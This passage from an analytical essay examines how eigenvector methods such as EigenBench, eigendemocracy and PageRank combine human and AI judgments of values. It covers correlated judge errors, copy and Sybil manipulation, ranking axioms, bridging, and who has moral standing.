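*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a somewhat smaller problem among ten open models, which together provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Newer judges may also be more reliable individually. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that the weakest of its eight judges reversed 32% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places, and the strongest reversed 12% to 15%. But judges can become more accurate without becoming more independent, because they can still share the errors that remain.

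EigenBench's margins of error don't account for errors that all the judges share. Chang and colleagues calculate the margins by resampling the comparisons, which shows how much the scores would vary with a different sample of verdicts. Collecting more verdicts narrows the margins, but it wouldn't correct a misunderstanding of kindness common to all the judges.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) gives an example of a shared bias. Model judges' ratings of another model's behaviour tended to match that model's description of itself, while people's ratings of the same behaviour did not. A researcher who compared only the models' ratings with the self-descriptions could conclude that both were accurate. EigenBench's kindness scores differ considerably from the models' ratings of themselves, so they don't show this pattern. But they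 could still reflect other shared biases, and finding those requires judges who don't have them.

People are one possible source of independent judgments. Kohli estimates that ten human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judgments, about twice as many as the nine models provided on the same kinds of question. But the estimate treats the people as interchangeable, and they were judging the meaning of sentences, not kindness.

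## Should human and AI judgments be weighted in one calculation?

If people can correct mistakes that AI judges share, someone has to decide how much weight human judgments get relative to AI ones. One option is to compute the weights as an eigenvector, which Aaronson suggested for politics in the post that introduced eigenmorality. Under "eigendemocracy", a person's opinion counts for more if trustworthy people trust that person. Trust depends on the topic, so a source is trustworthy on climate if many sources that are themselves trustworthy on climate or closely related subjects consider it trustworthy on climate.

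People would declare whom they trust, and the calculation would look for one very large group connected by trust. If that group agreed on a policy, its recommendation could become law even if others objected. A small minority could still block a decision if it included many of the experts in the field, because the large group would trust it a lot on that topic.

Aaronson had climate change in mind. He thought the experts agreed and the public broadly accepted them as experts, but policy didn't follow because well-funded opponents could set up think tanks that cited one another and looked like real science. In an eigendemocracy these opponents could still praise one another, but anyone could see how little outsiders trusted them. However, outsiders would also place little trust in a persecuted minority, and the method would overrule both groups.

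In the main rival proposal, by Robin Hanson, citizens vote on goals and a betting market predicts which policies will achieve them. Aaronson liked the idea but thought it too limited, because a bet on sea levels in 2200 takes too long to settle and no event settles a dispute about what society should care about. He claimed only that eigendemocracy might do better on average than majority voting. If the public regards people with evil beliefs as experts, eigendemocracy will produce evil results, as ordinary democracy would.

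### Trust declared to win a vote

If a trust network exists only to make political decisions, people can choose the outcome they want and then claim to trust whichever experts favour it. A commenter named Rahul raised this problem, which Aaronson came to see as the biggest one for eigendemocracy. When Google started, links between web pages contained useful information because people had made them for their own reasons. Aaronson conceded that eigendemocracy can improve on ordinary democracy only if the trust network has some other purpose that gives people a reason to be honest. He had no good answer for how to build such a network, only a vague idea of using Facebook.

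Andersen, Borgs and colleagues (2008), in *Trust-Based Recommendation Systems*, had already studied a method that avoids part of this problem. Some people vote yes or no on a question, and the rest only name people they trust. To advise someone who hasn't voted, the method follows trust links at random from that person until it reaches a voter, and recommends whichever answer it is more likely to reach. A group that wants a yes can't do better than voting yes, even by creating fake identities or trust links, because the method stops at the first voter. If it continued past voters, as PageRank does, voters could gain by changing whom they claim to trust.

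But this protection removes much of what makes eigendemocracy attractive, because trust now matters only for people who haven't made up their minds. If each verified citizen counted once, through either their own vote or the recommendation they received, and everyone had an opinion, the result would be an ordinary majority vote. The method also gives up transitivity, an intuitive property. Someone can trust group A more than group B, and B more than C, without trusting A more than C. Andersen and colleagues prove that no method can have transitivity along with four other properties they consider natural.

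### Adding people to EigenBench

EigenBench's designers tried combining human and AI judgments in their kindness ranking. In their hybrid, people judge the models but nobody scores the people. If hₖ is the row of trust that person k gives the models, the scores satisfy

t = (1 − p₁ − … − pₖ)tT + p₁h₁ + … + pₖhₖ,

where T contains the models' trust in one another. This is PageRank's equation, with human verdicts in place of the restart distribution. At each step the walk jumps to person k's scores with probability pₖ, and otherwise follows the models' trust.

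Chang and colleagues tried this with six models and two people, over a range of probabilities. When human judgments had no weight, the models' scores generally lay between the two people's. This is encouraging, but only weakly, because the comparison included only two people.

The designer decides how much people count by choosing the probabilities. Suppose the people give model A 80% of their trust and model B 20%, while both models give A 30% and B 70%. If the human probabilities add up to P, A's score is 0.3 + 0.5P, so A wins if P is above 0.4 and B wins if it is below. The eigenvector doesn't affect this result, because it only determines how much each model's verdicts count relative to the other's, and both models' verdicts are the same.

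### One model or ten?

A designer could avoid choosing these probabilities by scoring people and models together as judges. But then the result depends on how many of each there are. Suppose two people and one AI model judge a proposal. Each gives a trust of 2 to every judge of its own kind, including itself, and 1 to every judge of the other kind. After normalising, each person gives 20% of their trust to the model, and the model gives half of its trust to the people. If the people's combined score is H, the flows balance when

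0.2H = 0.5(1 − H),

so H is 71%. Now the model's owner enters ten copies of it. Each person gives 10/14 of their trust to the copies, each copy gives only 2/22 to the people, and H falls to 11%. No judge has changed its mind about anything.

| Weighting | People's share with one model | People's share with ten copies |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 67% | 17% |
| Eigenvector | 71% | 11% |
| Hybrid, 0.3 for each person | 60% | 60% |
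| Hybrid, 0.2 for each person | 40% | 40% |

If the people support the proposal and the model opposes it, copying the model reverses the result under both equal votes and the eigenvector. Sending restarts only to the two people, with a = 0.15, raises their share from 11% to 27%. They keep half only if a is at least 0.38, and someone has to choose that number too. The hybrid protects the people's share, but if several different models were judging, copies of one could still outweigh the others.

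An owner who runs many copies of a model may not be cheating, since companies routinely do this. One remedy is to weight judges by how independent they are. Under the formula Kohli used, ten identical copies count as exactly one judge because their errors are perfectly correlated. The human judges then regain the share they had before the model was copied.

Near-copies are harder to handle. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured error correlations among 21 configurations of AI judges that checked e-commerce data, and found an average of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. At those rates, ten judges from one family provide about as much evidence as 1.7 independent judges, and ten from ten families provide about as much as 2.5. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed doesn't eliminate shared errors. A rule of one vote per developer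 would therefore stop the most obvious copying but still count much of the same evidence several times. Moral questions also don't come with the correct answers needed to measure errors, so we can't tell whether judges agree because they are all right or because they are copies.

### What the axioms allow

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, asks which general requirements, or axioms, a rule can satisfy. Altman and Tennenholtz (2005), in *Ranking Systems*, proved that PageRank without restarts is the only ranking rule that satisfies five of them, on networks where chains of trust connect everyone:

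- *Isomorphism*: renaming the agents doesn't change the ranking.
- *Self-edge*: an agent that starts to endorse itself moves ahead of anyone it tied with, and the order of the others stays the same.
- *Vote by committee*: an agent can pass its trust through any number of new representatives who vote exactly as it did, without changing the order of the original agents.
- *Collapsing*: if two agents trust the same others but have no supporters in common, merging them doesn't change the order of everyone else.
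- *Proxy*: if several equally ranked agents trust only one intermediary, who trusts the same number of others, one can remove the intermediary and link each supporter directly to one of those others.

*Axiomatic Characterization of PageRank* (2020) gives a separate set of axioms for the full version with restarts.

Neither the committee axiom nor the collapsing axiom makes copying harmless in this example, because neither covers the ten copies. A committee gets its trust only from the agent that created it, whereas the people in the example trust each copy separately. Collapsing requires that the two agents have no supporters in common, but the copies all have the same supporters.

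The self-edge axiom is hard to accept in a moral ranking because it rewards self-praise. For networks that don't allow self-links, Altman and Tennenholtz suggest replacing the axiom with a version in which the agent exchanges links with a new page that links to nobody else. That exchange is the attack with a single Sybil, so a designer who wants to prevent it has to reject the axiom.

Altman and Tennenholtz (2008), in *Axiomatic Foundations for Ranking Systems*, consider two requirements for trading the number of supporters against their rank. Under transitivity, an agent with higher-ranked supporters, or with extra ones, should rank higher. A weaker version, which PageRank satisfies, compares only supporters who trust equally many agents. Under ranked independence, a comparison between two agents should depend only on how many supporters each has and how those supporters rank against one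 another, so if one high-ranked supporter outweighs two low-ranked ones in one case, it must do so in every case.

No rule satisfies both. Suppose P and Q each trust R and T, R and S each trust P and Q, and nobody trusts S. Then S ranks last, and P and Q tie because they have the same supporters. Transitivity puts R above P, because if R ranked no higher than P, R's supporters (P and Q) would be better than P's (R and S), and R would have to rank higher. R therefore has two middle-ranked supporters, while P has one of the highest-ranked, R, and the lowest-ranked, S.

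Now let P and Q trust R and S instead, and let T trust S. S has all of R's supporters plus one more, so it ranks above R. P still has one supporter who ranks above P and Q and one who ranks below them, and R still has P and Q. But the same reasoning now puts P above R, so the same pattern of support can lead to opposite rankings.

The conflict remains even if each agent can trust only one other, and even if chains of trust connect everyone. If respected supporters count for more, links between strangers can therefore determine whether two endorsements from ordinary agents outweigh one from a respected agent. That may be acceptable in a search engine, but citizens could reasonably object to it in a constitution.

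If transitivity is not required, a rule that satisfies ranked independence, ignores who the voters are and always rewards extra support must rank agents by counting their supporters. Altman and Tennenholtz also offer a compromise that counts supporters first and breaks ties by comparing the tied agents' strongest supporters.

### Votes, experts and bridges

Each way of combining judgments favours somebody's values and has its own weakness:

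| Method | Whose values win | How to game it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | The majority's | Add voters |
| Accuracy-weighted experts | Those of whoever does well on the test | Do well on the test, then slant the other answers |
| Bridging | Those that opposing camps share | Pose as a member of the other camp |
| Eigenvector | Those of the largest or most trusted group | Exchange trust, or add copies |

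Equal voting works in national elections because states register voters. Without such checks, little can replace equal voting. Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, worked out which rules treat the options alike and give nobody a reason to vote twice or stay at home. With two options, the most responsive of these rules picks the option that every voter chose, and flips a fair coin if the vote isn't unanimous. Bonifacio and Fioravanti, in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, show that no rule can meet these requirements without using chance.

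Weighting by accuracy has a sound basis for factual questions. If judges make independent mistakes on a yes-or-no question, and both answers are equally likely beforehand, the best weight for a judge who is right with probability q is log(q/(1 − q)). A model that is right 99% of the time then outweighs four people who are each right 75% of the time. That makes sense for chemistry questions, but using the same weights on a moral question would let the model's values override those of the four people because it was more accurate about chemistry.

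Bridging looks for agreement across a divide. On the social network X, users write Community Notes to correct or add context to posts, and other users rate the notes. As Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, explains, the system selects notes that different groups of users rate as helpful, by separating shared appreciation from viewpoint. In simplified form, it fits each rating to

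rating = shared quality + (user's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

Suppose 60 users on the left have a viewpoint of 1 and 40 on the right have a viewpoint of −1. Everyone on the left rates a note 1, and everyone on the right rates it 0. The note's average rating is 0.6, but its shared quality is 0.5, midway between the two camps' ratings. A second note that everyone rates 0.55 has a lower average but a higher shared quality, so it ranks above the first. The size of the camps doesn't matter in this example, which is an advantage over both majority voting and eigenjesus.

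Bridging rejects true notes that one camp refuses to accept and passes prejudices that both camps share. An attacker can also open accounts that rate like the other camp on most subjects, then use them to support the attacker's own note. If the main division were between people and AI models, bridging would in effect give the models a veto. Prost recommends bridging as one of several signals, with an agent's rank depending on its weakest. In simulations, this made fake identities and collusion lose rank beyond a small scale, but it also made honest users' ranks match their quality less closely.

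### Voting on an AI model's values

Developers already combine many people's judgments when they train a model on comparisons between pairs of answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that such training implements a voting rule, often unintentionally. The rule is close to the Borda count, which scores an option by how often it beats the others.

Adding a near-copy of a candidate can change the winner of a Borda count, even if the voters stay the same. Suppose 60 people prefer answer A to answer B and 40 prefer B, so A wins. Then someone adds C, a slightly worse version of B. The 60 rank the answers A, B, C, and the 40 rank them B, C, A. An answer gets one point each time a voter ranks it above another answer, so B now wins with 140 points to A's 120. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) shows that standard training methods are also sensitive to near-copies.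 In EigenBench each model is both a candidate and a judge, so a copy can distort the result in both roles.

People could instead vote on the written principles that guide a model, which the company usually decides itself. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) proposes treating the choice as an election with several winners, in which the candidates are values and the winners form the constitution. Suppose 60% of voters support one list of ten principles, 40% support another, and the constitution has room for ten. Choosing the most popular principles gives the majority all ten places, while a proportional rule gives it six and the minority four. If the two groups did not interact and the members of each cooperated equally well among themselves, eigenjesus would give the whole score to the 60%.

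An election of this kind makes the choice of rule public, but it still needs a list of voters. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* notes that a constitution leaves open whose principles it should contain. No voting rule can decide whether AI models should be on the list, or how many votes ten copies of one model should get.

### Whose interests count?

Three properties are easy to confuse. An agent is trustworthy as a judge if its verdicts are usually right, has moral merit if it behaves well, and has moral standing if its interests matter for their own sake. A cruel person may judge other people's kindness accurately, and still has an interest in not being tortured. An AI model may or may not have interests, whether it comes first or last in a kindness ranking.

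Infants and many animals neither judge anyone nor cooperate in the sense these scores require, but most people think their suffering matters. An infant's row in the cooperation matrix is all zeros, so its eigenjesus score is zero, and treating it kindly or neglecting it doesn't change anyone else's score. If eigenmoses counts the infant's failure to cooperate as −1, the infant scores as badly as a bot that always defects, and in a mostly cooperative group, looking after it lowers an adult's score.

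Taking scores from the columns, as PageRank does, would let an infant score well if respected people cared about it. But standing would then depend on popularity, so a family dog would probably outrank a farm pig.

A defender can fairly reply that ordinary democracy doesn't give infants or animals a vote either. But a ballot isn't meant to measure how much someone matters, and voters can choose to protect those who have no vote. The same defence works for eigendemocracy if it is used only to decide whose advice to follow, but not for a cooperation score meant to measure how well people treat others, because that score leaves out how they treat infants.

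One repair is to give every agent a fixed allowance, as Hubbell did. Each agent's score could be an allowance of 1 plus a tenth of the total score of the agents it is kind to. If two adults, X and Y, are kind to each other, and X is also kind to an infant whom Y neglects, the infant scores 1, X scores 1.21 and Y scores 1.12. Kindness to the infant now raises X's score, but only because the designer put the infant on the list of recipients. An AI model on the list would also receive an allowance, and ten copies of it would receive ten allowances. The designer therefore has to decide who has standing before running the calculation.

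In a system based on opinions, guardians could also speak for those who can't judge, as parents and animal welfare groups already do for infants and animals. Someone would have to choose the guardians and check that they aren't pursuing their own interests. Guardians don't help with eigenmorality, because they can report what an infant needs but can't cooperate on its behalf.

In the most defensible version, people decide by some open political process whose interests count and how much say AI models have, and eigenvector weights are used only to identify reliable judges on particular topics. Chang and colleagues' hybrid can work this way if its designers publish and justify the human probabilities. Defenders of this version still have to show that the weights identify better judges than a plain average would, and they have to get honest reports of trust from people who know what the reports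 are for.
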